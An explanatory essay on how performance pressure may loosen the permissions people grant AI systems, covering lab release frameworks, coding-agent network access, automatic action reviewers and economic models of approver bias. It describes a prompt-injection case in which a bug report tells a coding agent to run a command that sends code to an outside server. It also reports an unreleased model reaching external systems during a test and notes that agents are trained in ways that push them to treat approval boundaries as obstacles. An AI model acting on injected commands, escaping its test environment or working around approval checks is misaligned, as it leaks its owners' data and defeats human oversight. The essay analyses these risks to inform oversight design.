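# Performance pressure on the people who approve AI capabilities

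## Who decides what an AI system may do, and who wants it to do more?

People at an AI company decide what each of its systems may do, including whether a new model goes on sale, which requests it answers, and which actions it may take on a user's computer without asking first. Other people, in the same company or among its customers, want the system to bring in revenue, attract users, or produce finished software. Sometimes the people who make the decisions also want these results themselves. When the two groups are separate, the decision-makers work with colleagues who gain from every approval, and one may reasonably worry that this will lead them to approve too often.

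The permitted set is everything an AI system may currently do: the capabilities its maker has released, the requests it answers, and the actions it takes without asking. An approver is a person, team or program that decides whether something enters the permitted set. A deployer is a person or team that uses the system within the permitted set and is judged by managers or customers on the results. Widening is any growth of the permitted set over time, whatever the cause. Performance pressure is anything that leaves an approver worse off for refusing, such as a deadline, a revenue target, a complaint or a rival's release.

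A coding agent is a program built on a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to finish a task for a programmer. Partway through, it may need a software library that it can only get from the internet. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The programmer would often prefer it on, since a blocked download can stall the whole job. But an open connection also lets the agent send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, cites an example attack from OpenAI's documentation in which a bug report contains a command and a request to run it and provide the output. The command sends the latest code change to an outside server, so an agent that runs it leaks its owner's code. Security people call this prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions arrive inside material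 that the agent was only supposed to read.

### Releases, safeguards and single actions

The largest decision is whether to release a model at all. Several labs have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a report on the risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and an oversight trust are told of the decision afterwards. At this level, approval is only partly separate from the pressure to release,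 since the people who study the risk do not ship models but the chief executive who signs off is also responsible for the company's sales.

Releasing a more capable model makes smaller permissions more consequential. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Giving a coding agent internet access is therefore a bigger decision when the agent runs on Astra.

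After a model is released, approvers still decide which requests it will serve. They can train it to refuse dangerous tasks, put a classifier (a separate model that screens requests and answers) in front of it, route doubtful cases to human reviewers, or limit some abilities to customers whose identity they have checked. OpenAI lists all of these in its framework. Anthropic also uses classifiers and exempts some trusted users from them. According to OpenAI (2025), its platform safety teams did the day-to-day work of writing the usage policies, watching how people use the models and acting against violations. If the programmer asks the coding agent to probe a company's servers for weaknesses, the agent might help if the account belongs to a security firm with trusted access but refuse if the account is anonymous, regardless of the network setting.

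The most frequent decisions are about whether an agent may take a single action. In Codex, a sandbox restricts which files and connections the agent can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask the user. That request is called a permission prompt. A user who tires of prompts can write an allow rule, which permits a whole class of actions from then on, or use automatic review, in which a separate model approves or blocks each request.

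Network access can be widened in small steps, none of which looks dramatic next to the one before. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an on/off setting for the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers. If it is on, the user can start from an empty list of sites and add to it, use a ready-made list of sites that programmers commonly download from, or open every site. A further restriction limits the agent to request types meant for fetching data rather than sending it. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes similar options for a rival product: extend the list of permitted hosts, replace GitHub's recommended list with a tighter one, or turn the firewall off.

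Where an agent runs determines who approves what it may do. On a hobbyist's laptop, the hobbyist decides. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex under a managed policy that lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can also impose requirements that the engineers using the agent cannot override, so although those engineers are deployers, someone else sets the agent's limits.

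### Why labs divide the work

One reason to separate these roles is independent judgement. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI explain why they had a second model approve the working agent's actions instead of asking the agent to approve its own. Training has optimized the working agent to complete the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. Similarly, even an honest product manager with a launch date is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe.

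The people who approve AI capabilities also differ in expertise. Trębacz and colleagues note that users approve commands they do not fully understand, some from fatigue and others from lack of knowledge. Few programmers can tell at a glance whether a long command leaks a password, and even fewer could assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a lab wants specialists involved in that decision.

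Division also leaves a record of who decided and why. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. On a much smaller scale, Codex can export logs that show whether each action went through and whether a setting or a user approved it.

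Approvers still work alongside the people who build the products. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, who would set risk thresholds, determine when a deployment needs restrictions, and work across the research, policy and product teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company later disbanded the preparedness team and spread its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies having disbanded it. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

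### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can mistakenly allow a connection through which an agent leaks code, or mistakenly block a harmless download and leave a programmer waiting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announces automatic review for the company's coding agent, warns customers to expect both kinds of mistake.

Harmful and harmless requests often look alike. The same command can fetch a library or send out a secret, depending on an address the approver has never seen. Any rule strict enough to stop every harmful connection will also stop some harmless ones, and relaxing it will let some harmful ones through. An approver can reduce both kinds of error at once only with better evidence.

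Anthropic's reviewer shows the trade in numbers. It has a quick first filter, followed by a more careful look at whatever the filter flags. The blog gu-log (2026) summarizes the results that Anthropic published:

| Test set | Error | First filter alone | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions | Wrong refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Wrong approvals | 6.6% | 17% |
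| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Wrong approvals | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second review removes nearly all the needless interruptions but roughly triples the share of data leaks that get through. The 52 real cases are too few to estimate the 17% figure precisely, but the larger set of invented cases shows a change in the same direction. Somebody at Anthropic had to choose the balance between interruptions and missed leaks. A reviewing model has no career to protect, so performance pressure at this level falls on the people who tune it.

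Let *p* be the chance that a given connection does harm, *H* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit lost when the approver refuses a harmless one. The average loss is *pH* from approving and (1 − *p*)*B* from refusing, so the approver should say yes whenever *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a leak does 99 times as much damage as a stalled task, the limit is 1%. Suppose the approver also faces a personal penalty *C* for any refusal, right or wrong, such as an angry message, an extra meeting or a reputation for being difficult. An approver who weighs that penalty too will say yes whenever *p* is below (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *H*). If *C* is as large as *B*, the limit doubles to 2%, although the connection is no safer or more useful.

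Some of the pressure to allow more comes from customer complaints. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported that Codex could not reach the sites they needed even though they had chosen full access, and asked OpenAI to fix it. The complaint alone doesn't show whether the block was a mistake or was justified but annoying to the customer.

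### The hypothesis

The claim at issue is that approvers who do not ship, but work beside people who do, permit more over time than the evidence of safety warrants. In terms of the calculation, this is a claim about *C*. If testing shows that a class of connections is safer than people had thought, *p* falls and more requests pass an unchanged limit because the approvers have learned something. If the permission becomes more valuable, *B* rises and so does the proper limit. Anthropic made automatic review the default for most paying plans in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* included safety data, but also reported that, at business customers that had adopted the feature, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That figure is a deployer's measure, relevant to *B* but not to *p*.

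Neither excuse applies to widening that comes from *C*. Even a constant *C* results in some permissions that should have been refused, and these accumulate if nobody removes old ones. If *C* grows, each new decision is also looser than the last.

The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the observation that permitted sets grow. They do, and much of that growth may be warranted, but they also shrink. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a test. It also paused its largest planned run of one kind of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Approvers who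 always yielded to pressure would not behave like this, but one retreat after a public incident is weak evidence of how approvers act in ordinary weeks.

The claim that labs race each other is a separate one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one lab stops alone, the least careful developers take the lead. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards, under stated conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Such a race would loosen a lab's rules even if one person did all the approving and shipping, so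 the race alone doesn't show whether dividing the work makes matters worse. The two claims can overlap, though, because a rival's release can become a reason to pressure an approver.

To find that out, one has to compare decisions made under the divided arrangement with the same decisions made by people who both approve and deploy. For the coding agent, this means comparing a security team or a separate reviewer with programmers who approve their own agents' requests. The programmers are not especially cautious. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no sandbox, and that a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might write.

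Raw approval rates don't show whether a separate reviewer is stricter than users. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count, while OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample from March 2026. But the products differ, and OpenAI's sample consisted of requests that users had already approved, so a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. The same reviewer blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. A fair test would give both kinds of approver the same requests, count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and repeat the test months later.

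Comparing whole companies is even harder. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI is the closest example of a lab without separate approvers. But it differs from its rivals in too many other ways for a comparison to show what difference separate approvers make.

How much an AI system may do depends on its initial permissions as well as on how they drift. A security team that starts with a short list of allowed sites and adds a few every month under pressure is drifting as the hypothesis predicts. After a year, it may still permit far less than a programmer who allowed every public site on the first day by entering a single asterisk.

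## Why might an approver say yes more often as time goes on?

Suppose an engineer asks a company's security team to let a coding agent connect to a new site. The team estimates a 2% chance that approval leads to harm 100 times as large as the value of the engineer's finished job to the company. For simplicity, assume the company gets the job's value whether or not harm follows. The expected harm from approving is then twice the benefit, so the team should refuse.

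The team does not feel those harms and benefits as the company does. If the connection leaks code, they share the blame with the engineer who wanted it and the vendor who built the agent. If they refuse, the engineer complains only to them. Say they expect to take the blame for 30% of the harm, while the complaint bothers them as much as the lost job hurts the company. They then weigh 0.6 for the blame against 1 for the complaint, and approve.

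The same distortion can also make an approver refuse when they should approve. If the chance of harm at a site is only 0.5%, the expected harm is 0.5 and the benefit is still 1, so the team should approve. But an approver who would take all the blame for a leak, and who feels only a tenth of the benefit because the engineer gets the credit, weighs 0.5 against 0.1 and refuses.

In general, an approver who feels a share *s* of the harm *H* and a share *g* of the benefit *B* says yes whenever the chance of harm is below (*g*/*s*) × (*B*/*H*). With *B* at 1 and *H* at 100, the limits are:

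| Share of harm felt | Share of benefit felt | Approves when the chance of harm is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 100% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

The person in the last row has very little at stake but still gets every case right, because only the ratio between the shares matters. Over time that ratio can shift, or it can stay the same while wrong approvals accumulate. Economists who study officials, regulators and managers have described how both can happen, mostly without assuming that anyone is corrupt.

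### Refused applicants complain

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether to grant someone a benefit. The official studies the case and reaches the right answer with probability *q*. The applicant knows whether the benefit is deserved but wants it regardless. The applicant therefore complains about a wrong refusal, which may lead a superior to investigate, but keeps quiet about a wrong approval. The superior can find wrong approvals only by checking approvals without any hint about which ones are bad. The official receives a penalty whenever an investigation exposes an error.

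Suppose the official is right 90% of the time and has concluded that a request should fail. The superior investigates every complaint and audits 5% of approvals. Refusing carries a 10% risk of a penalty, which is the chance that the refusal is a mistake, while approving carries a risk of 90% × 5%, or 4.5%. Approving is therefore safer for the official, even though it is probably wrong. To make honesty the safer choice, the superior would have to audit more than 11% of approvals, or more than 43% if the official were less competent and right only 70% of the time.

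Superiors have a reason not to audit that much, since most approvals are fine and checking them finds nothing. In one version of the model, the cost of auditing rises with the square of the audit rate. If the superior weighs that cost only against the errors that audits would correct, the best audit rate is 10% for the better official and 30% for the worse one. Both rates are too low to keep the officials honest, and Prendergast proves that this is always the case under this cost assumption.

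This is one way approvals can loosen over time without anyone changing a rule or making a threat. Suppose the superior has time for 60 audits a month. If the 90% official approves 500 requests a month, the audits cover 12% of them, and the official has a reason to refuse honestly. If approvals grow to 1,000 a month, the same 60 audits cover 6%, and giving in becomes safer.

Requests from coding agents fit the model fairly well. An engineer whose connection is approved has no reason to report that it was too risky, and the people whose data leaks may never find out. Auditing should be easier, though. In Prendergast's example, a police chief would have to look through everyone the officers did not arrest, whereas a company can log every action it lets an agent take and draw a sample, although the sample may never be read.

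Organisations can also adapt to the problem. In Prendergast's model, a superior who wants careful officials ignores some valid complaints and checks more approvals than would otherwise be worthwhile. If officials can wait for more evidence, decisions also take longer, because officials worry less about complaints when they are surer of a refusal. These changes make the office unpleasant to deal with, and applicants get the benefit less often than they would if officials weren't tempted to give in. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) similarly argues that restricting clients' ability to complain can be efficient when they and the organisation want different things. Complaints should therefore make officials more lenient mainly in organisations that respond to every complaint and neglect their audits.

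### Approvers avoid public criticism

A complaint to a superior stays inside the organisation. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, considers what happens when the applicant can embarrass an approver in front of peers and future employers. The approvers are commissioners who regulate electricity prices in US states, and the applicants are electricity companies.

A commissioner can be tough, by opening a formal review to cut a company's prices, or generous, by leaving prices alone. A review is right if the company's costs have fallen; otherwise it wastes money. The company knows its costs, but the commissioner has only an estimate, which is more reliable if the commissioner is competent. Commissioners want to make good decisions, but they also want outsiders to think they are competent. The company exploits this by announcing that it will publicise any mistaken review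 and say nothing when a needed review doesn't happen.

Able commissioners are happy for outsiders to see the quality of their decisions, so they follow their cost estimates. Less able commissioners know that a review is more likely to embarrass them than outsiders would expect, while inaction doesn't show whether they judged correctly. If they care enough about reputation, they sometimes leave prices alone even when they believe costs have fallen. They don't always do this, because if only able commissioners opened reviews, opening one would prove ability and the less able would want to open them too. The more they care about reputation, the more often they leave prices alone.

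Leaver used the length of commissioners' terms to test this account against the older idea of regulatory capture, in which companies buy favourable decisions with bribes or other rewards. If this account is right, short terms should make reviews rarer, because commissioners are closer to their next job and care more about their reputation. Under capture, reviews should be rarer when terms are long, because a company and a commissioner have time to build a corrupt relationship.

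The data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. A six-year term, compared with a five-year term, was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance that a company faced a review in a given year. The rise was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as one would expect if commissioners with longer terms were more willing to open justified reviews. An extra year in the term was also associated with electricity bills about $20 a year lower for the average household. The 2009 version in the *American Economic Review* also reports more reviews and lower bills with longer terms, and Leaver again rejects capture as the explanation.

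Longer terms might also help because commissioners get better at the job. Leaver replies that reviews dropped straight away in states that shortened their terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. Reviews were becoming rarer everywhere in the 1980s, so a drop alone is weak evidence. But between 1982 and 1990 the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in the five states that changed their terms, nearly all by shortening them, compared with a fall from 57% to 24% in states that kept long terms. With so few states, that difference is only borderline significant. The records also don't consistently show whether a company or a commission had asked for a review, although the lower bills suggest that companies seeking higher prices did not cause the result.

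If this explanation is right, an individual commissioner should also become more generous as the end of a term approaches, even though their powers stay the same. Leaver did not have data on individual commissioners and left this test to later research.

The companies' threat works because they know their own costs better than the commissioner does. A product team has a similar advantage over a safety reviewer because it sees every day how customers use the product. The team can list many harmless requests that the reviewer blocked, but the reviewer can seldom list as many disasters that the blocks prevented.

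### Blame can make approvers too strict

Leaver's model can also produce the opposite bias. If outsiders publicise only the times when a commissioner was wrongly generous, less able commissioners make tough decisions to avoid being exposed. If outsiders learn about every mistake, or about none, the bias disappears. So fear of criticism pushes approvers towards whichever answer is less likely to get them into trouble.

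People often say drug regulators are too cautious because a patient injured by an approved drug is easier to identify than one who would have benefited from a rejected drug. The same argument could apply to releasing an AI model. If a lab releases a model that helps somebody carry out an attack, the people who approved it may have to explain themselves to journalists and courts. If they hold back a safe model, outsiders may never learn that it existed. But the lab's sales staff and chief executive will know, and the chief executive's opinion may matter more to the approver's career than outsiders' opinions.

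The consequences of a wrong refusal and a wrong approval look more unequal when the decision is about a single action by a coding agent. A wrong refusal stops the job within seconds, in front of the person who asked for it, while a wrong approval usually has no visible effect. If an approver allows 30 connections that each have a 2% chance of doing harm, there is about a 55% chance that none of them does. An approver who has avoided 30 complaints and seen no harm may come to feel that blame is remote, even though the next connection is as dangerous as the first.

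An accident can quickly reverse this. Once a leak makes the news, people look for the next wrong approval, and refusals become easier to defend. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped into external systems. That would fit this pattern, but it would equally fit a sensible response to new evidence. If blame works this way, permissions would probably loosen in quiet periods and tighten after incidents, rather than widen steadily.

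### Speed and overload

An approver can also become more permissive without fearing anyone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Its opening example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure.

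In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has limited attention and gives more of it to the tasks that pay best. If an employer raises the reward for one task, the worker gives less attention to the others unless their rewards rise too, and the employer cannot raise the reward for something it cannot observe. The best contract may therefore be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work accurately.

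An approver's speed is easier to measure than their care. A reviewer who handles 20 requests in a 40-hour week can spend two hours on each. If a manager sets a target of 40, the reviewer has one hour for each, and the weekly report shows that productivity has doubled but not what the reviewer would have found in the second hour.

A reviewer in a hurry makes more mistakes, both in approving capabilities and in refusing them. Hurrying makes the set of permitted capabilities grow faster only if approving is quicker than refusing. It often is, because a refusal needs an explanation and may be appealed, while an approval finishes the review. But some systems refuse by default anything that no one gets around to approving. In those systems, a shortage of time keeps the permitted set small and creates a backlog.

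Managers face a similar problem when they sign off on work they have no time to examine. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. A superior with formal authority may know too little about the options to choose among them. If the subordinate knows more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to do nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, while the superior keeps formal authority. The factors that the paper says increase a subordinate's real authority include overload, urgency, lenient rules and having several superiors.

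Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 20 is bad, and that an approver refuses every bad request they examine properly but approves whatever they don't have time to examine. If they can examine 80% of requests, they approve 96%, and bad approvals make up 1% of all requests. If the workload grows until they can examine only 20%, the approval rate rises by only three percentage points, to 99%, but bad approvals quadruple to 4% of all requests.

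Approving requests without examining them can even be the right policy. Suppose 5% of requests are bad, and a bad request does 10 units of harm while a good one brings 1 unit of benefit. Approving an unexamined request then brings an average loss of 0.5 and an average gain of 0.95, so refusing all unexamined requests would be worse than approving them. The better remedy is to hire more approvers or cut the number of requests, but an overloaded approver can't do either. Coding agents make this harder because they can ask for permission far more often than a human colleague would. A company that adds agents without adding people to supervise them shifts real authority to the agents and their users, even if its written rules don't change.

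### The case for dividing the work

Economics gives a reason to keep approval and deployment in separate hands, even though separate approvers are exposed to complaints, criticism and overwork. Combining the two roles also has its own problems. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who divides many small tasks between two equally capable workers does best by giving one the hard-to-measure tasks and the other the easy-to-measure tasks. The employer can then reward the second worker strongly for results without drawing the first away from careful work.

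It is easier to measure how much software someone ships than how well they judge its risks. If one person does both, a bonus for shipping draws their attention away from the risks. A company that splits the work between two people can pay the deployer for results and give the approver a salary that doesn't depend on how much ships. This is a good argument for splitting the work, provided the company really does keep the approver's pay separate. A bonus tied to company revenue, or a target for turnaround time, would again draw the approver's attention away from the risks.

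Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks among workers. A factory cannot always hire one person to produce quickly and another to produce well. Likewise, an approver has to be both prompt and careful about the same request.

Dividing the work can also improve the search for evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider a decision-maker who needs information for and against a proposal and can reward investigators only according to the final decision. A single investigator who has found evidence in favour has little reason to keep looking, because evidence against would cancel the first finding and leave the decision where it would have been with no evidence. Appointing two investigators works better if each gains when their own side wins, as opposing lawyers do in court, because both then have a reason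 to keep looking.

This kind of division, however, requires three roles: an advocate for the proposal, an advocate against it, and someone who decides. A security team that hears only from engineers who want access is deciding without an opposing advocate. If the team also has to find the objections, it fills both roles and needs some reward for finding good objections. A company that thanks its deployers for every launch and scolds its approvers for every delay rewards advocacy for the proposal and punishes advocacy against it. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument supports separate approvers only where they benefit from making well-founded refusals.

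### Growth without a looser standard

The permitted set can also grow when approvers become no less strict. Suppose that each review has a 5% chance of approving a bad request, that the applicant can resubmit after each refusal, and that approvals are never reconsidered. The chance that the request has been approved after *n* reviews is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after 10 reviews and 64% after 20.

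A company with 100 such requests in circulation would therefore expect to have approved about 40 of them after ten rounds, even if its reviewers caught 95% of the bad requests in each round. If pressure doubled the error rate to 10%, it would expect to have approved about 65. The total grows even without pressure, but pressure makes it grow faster.

The calculation assumes that each review is independent of the others, but real reviews are not. A reviewer who remembers the last refusal, or who can read the reasons for it, may be less likely to approve something by mistake. But applicants also learn which wording works and which reviewer is easiest to persuade. The true figure could be higher or lower than 40%, but if approvals are permanent, the overall chance of approval rises with each further attempt that has a real chance of success.

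Banning resubmission would be a crude solution, because some good requests are approved only on a second attempt. If a good request passes each review with probability 80%, allowing one resubmission raises its chance of approval to 96%. The share of bad requests that are approved grows because refused requests can be resubmitted, while approvals stay in place. Suppose the company re-examines its permissions and, in each round, has a 5% chance of catching and removing any given bad one. The share of bad requests that are approved at any time then levels off at 50% instead of heading towards 100%. With a 20% chance of removal, it levels off at 20%.

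None of this depends on who does the approving. A programmer working alone who sees the same permission prompt every day and eventually clicks "always allow" has gone through the same process, with no security team involved and nobody complaining. A growing list of permissions is therefore poor evidence that dividing the work has weakened anyone's judgement.

### Lowering the bar on purpose

Even a standard that visibly falls may be a good policy. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) studies a regulator who decides whether to approve a product while the company that makes it runs and pays for the tests. The main example is a drug. The regulator commits at the start to the evidence it will require, but the company can stop testing at any time.

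If the regulator ran the tests itself, the best rule would be to approve once its confidence in the product rose to one fixed level and reject once it fell to another. The company's freedom to quit changes this. Suppose that approving a product that works is worth 1 to the regulator and approving one that doesn't is worth −4. Approval is then better than rejection whenever the regulator is more than 80% confident that the product works. The regulator might still require 95%, because further testing is informative and the company is paying for most of it.

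Now suppose early results are disappointing and the company is about to give up. If it quits, the regulator gets nothing. If the regulator offers to approve at 90% instead, the company may find it worthwhile to continue. An approval at 90% is worth 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5 on average, less than the 0.75 from an approval at 95% but better than nothing. So the regulator gains by lowering the threshold, even though it now expects one approval in ten to be a mistake instead of one in twenty.

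McClellan proves that the best rule extends this idea. The bar stays fixed until the results are so poor that the company would quit testing. From then on, the regulator lowers the bar each time the evidence reaches a new low, just enough to keep the company testing, and does not raise it again if the results improve. If the evidence falls below a final limit, the regulator rejects the product. As a result, products that took a long time to win approval are more likely to be bad than those that passed quickly. The same pattern would appear if the company had worn the regulator down.

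The regulator in this model has no career to protect and takes no bribes. McClellan finds that the same result can arise even when the regulator can't commit itself in advance. The bar can also rise when the company knows more about its product than the regulator does. A company that reports good prospects may then get a fast track, with a bar that starts unusually low and goes up if the early results are poor.

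Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where a company must decide whether to pay for a final, expensive trial. To encourage the company to run it, a regulator may rationally promise to accept weaker results than it would demand if it could reconsider after the trial. But they find no case for this leniency when the regulator is confident that the trial is cheap enough for the company to run anyway.

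That condition matters for AI companies. A team might well drop a minor feature if safety testing takes too long. It probably won't drop a flagship model, because the company has already spent too much on it and rivals are selling theirs, so the lab's approvers have less reason to lower their standards to keep the testing going. With coding agents, the likelier danger is that users will bypass the approver. OpenAI's researchers found that frustrated users switched to a mode with no sandbox. A reviewer who relaxes the rules slightly to keep users in the sandbox may therefore prevent more harm than one who insists on the original rules and drives them out of it. This goes beyond McClellan's model, in which a company that walks away cannot sell the product, but the reasoning is similar.

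Other signs of capture are just as ambiguous. In the model in *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004), large firms generally do better than small ones and the regulator usually benefits from a fairly low standard, even though no firm has captured the regulator. If an approver used to demand 95% confidence and now accepts 90%, that change alone doesn't show whether the approver gave in to pressure. It would help to know whether the applicant was really about to withdraw, and whether 90% confidence was still enough to make approval worth the risk.

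## How can pressure be told apart from learning?

A reviewer who has handled one team's requests for a year will probably approve the latest ones faster than the first. The team may have worn the reviewer down, or the reviewer may have learned enough about how the team works to need less evidence about each new request. The approval records could look the same either way.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that has no preference for any company, and finds that large companies still come out ahead. Some of this pattern can therefore arise without favouritism. The economist George Stigler had advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. On that advice, one would conclude that large drug companies had captured the American regulator, because they plainly gained from drug regulation. Among drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, for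 example, Mary Olson found that companies with more employees and more applications got their approvals sooner.

### Why familiar applicants wait less

The regulator in the model watches test results on a drug and keeps a running estimate of how dangerous it is. At any moment it can approve the drug or wait for more results. Waiting annoys patients who want the drug. But if the regulator approves a dangerous drug, it loses its reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug later does not restore that reputation. So the regulator waits as long as further results have a good enough chance of changing its mind.

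The same reasoning applies to a coding agent's internet access. Suppose an approver accepts any connection with less than a 1% chance of harm, and two teams each request one that seems to carry a 0.8% chance. The approver knows the first team's systems well and is sure the true figure is between 0.7% and 0.9%. More testing would not change the decision, so the approver says yes at once. The second team is new, and its connection is equally likely to carry a 0.1% or a 1.5% chance of harm. The average is still 0.8%, but it makes sense to wait for a test because it might show that the connection is over the limit.

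A company that submits many drugs becomes familiar to the regulator in this way. In Carpenter's formula, four approved drugs cut the regulator's uncertainty about the general safety of a company's drugs, measured as a variance, to a fifth of its starting value. Large companies submit more drugs, so on average they wait less for approval. Up to a point, familiarity shortens the wait even for a company whose drugs have been more dangerous than average, because the regulator knows what to expect from it.

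In the model, the first drug for a disease also has an advantage. If it cures half the patients, an equally good second drug can cure only half of those who remain, or a quarter of the original number, so fewer people demand it. Large companies are often first, which gives them a second advantage unrelated to learning. This advantage involves pressure, since the regulator responds more to patients who are better organised. Carpenter's regulator is neutral between companies, but it still gives way to people who want drugs quickly.

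Carpenter allows that capture may happen and shows that it could add to large companies' advantages. But the two explanations make some different predictions. If familiarity explains large companies' advantage, the advantage should shrink, perhaps to nothing, once researchers compare them with small companies that have submitted as many drugs. A company's safety record should also strongly affect how fast it gets approvals, which capture theory does not predict. At an AI company, one could check whether the fastest approvals go to the teams with the longest and cleanest records or to the teams that bring in the most revenue. The answer would be clear only if those were different teams.

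### Approvals before a deadline

If approvals cluster just before a launch date, the date has probably influenced them. Evidence arrives when tests finish, and there is no reason for most tests to finish in the last week of a quarter. Researchers have looked for this clustering in American drug approvals, which have target dates.

A rise in approvals just before a deadline can be harmless, because deadlines also prompt teams to finish their tests and reviewers to finish pending reviews. An honest reviewer might therefore issue more approvals and more refusals that week. The rise is more suspicious if only approvals increase, or if the capabilities approved that week later cause more trouble than the rest.

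This test also misses constant pressure. A security team that hears complaints every day is no more likely to give way in one week than in another. Permission prompts from coding agents arrive around the clock, and most aren't tied to a launch date, so the records would show no temporary rise in approvals if people steadily approved too many.

### Whether the added approvals fail more often

Suppose a company approves 100 capabilities in year one and later withdraws 3 of them as unsafe. In year two it approves 150 and withdraws 9, so the failure rate rises from 3% to 6%. If 100 of the second year's approvals would also have passed in year one, and these still fail at 3%, they account for 3 of the withdrawals. The other 50 account for 6, a failure rate of 12%.

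| Group | Approved | Withdrawn | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year one | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Year two, all approvals | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Year two, would have passed in year one | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Year two, added approvals | 50 | 6 | 12% |

The added approvals failed four times as often as the old kind, a difference that can't be seen in the 6% average. If better testing had shown that 50 more capabilities were as safe as the first 100, we would expect only one or two of them to be withdrawn.

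The 12% figure assumes that the old kind of approval still fails at 3%. If every request had become riskier in a way reviewers could not see, perhaps because the underlying model was more capable, all 150 approvals might have had the same 6% chance of failing without any change in the standard. To find out, someone has to check which of the second year's approvals would have passed under the first year's rules. The numbers are also so small that, even if the true failure rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large at least a quarter of the time.

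Harm can also take a long time to appear. Suppose that only a third of failures are discovered within a year of approval. A year after approving the second batch, the company would know about 3 of its 9 failures. The batch would seem to have a failure rate of 2%, better than the 3% for the first batch, whose failures have all had time to appear. A fair comparison therefore requires counting each batch's failures over the same length of time after approval. It also requires equally thorough monitoring, because a company that searches harder for failures will find more.

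Finally, the old standard may have been too strict. The right limit on the failure rate, *B*/(*B* + *H*), depends on the stakes. If the harm from a failure is five times the benefit of a good approval, the limit is about 17% and the added approvals were worthwhile as a group, but if the harm is 20 times the benefit, the limit is just under 5% and they were not. When an approver accepts the safest requests first, the next ones are always riskier, so the added approvals would have a higher failure rate even if the approver had been right to relax the standard.

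### Whether the rules ever tighten

An approver who weighs evidence properly cannot expect new evidence to be reassuring. If the estimated risk of a capability is 1% today, new results may lower it to 0.5% or raise it to 1.5%, but on average they should leave it at 1%. If the approver could already predict that the estimate would fall, the estimate should be lower now. Rules that follow the evidence should therefore tighten now and then. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, eight changes in a row would all loosen the rules only once in 256 times.

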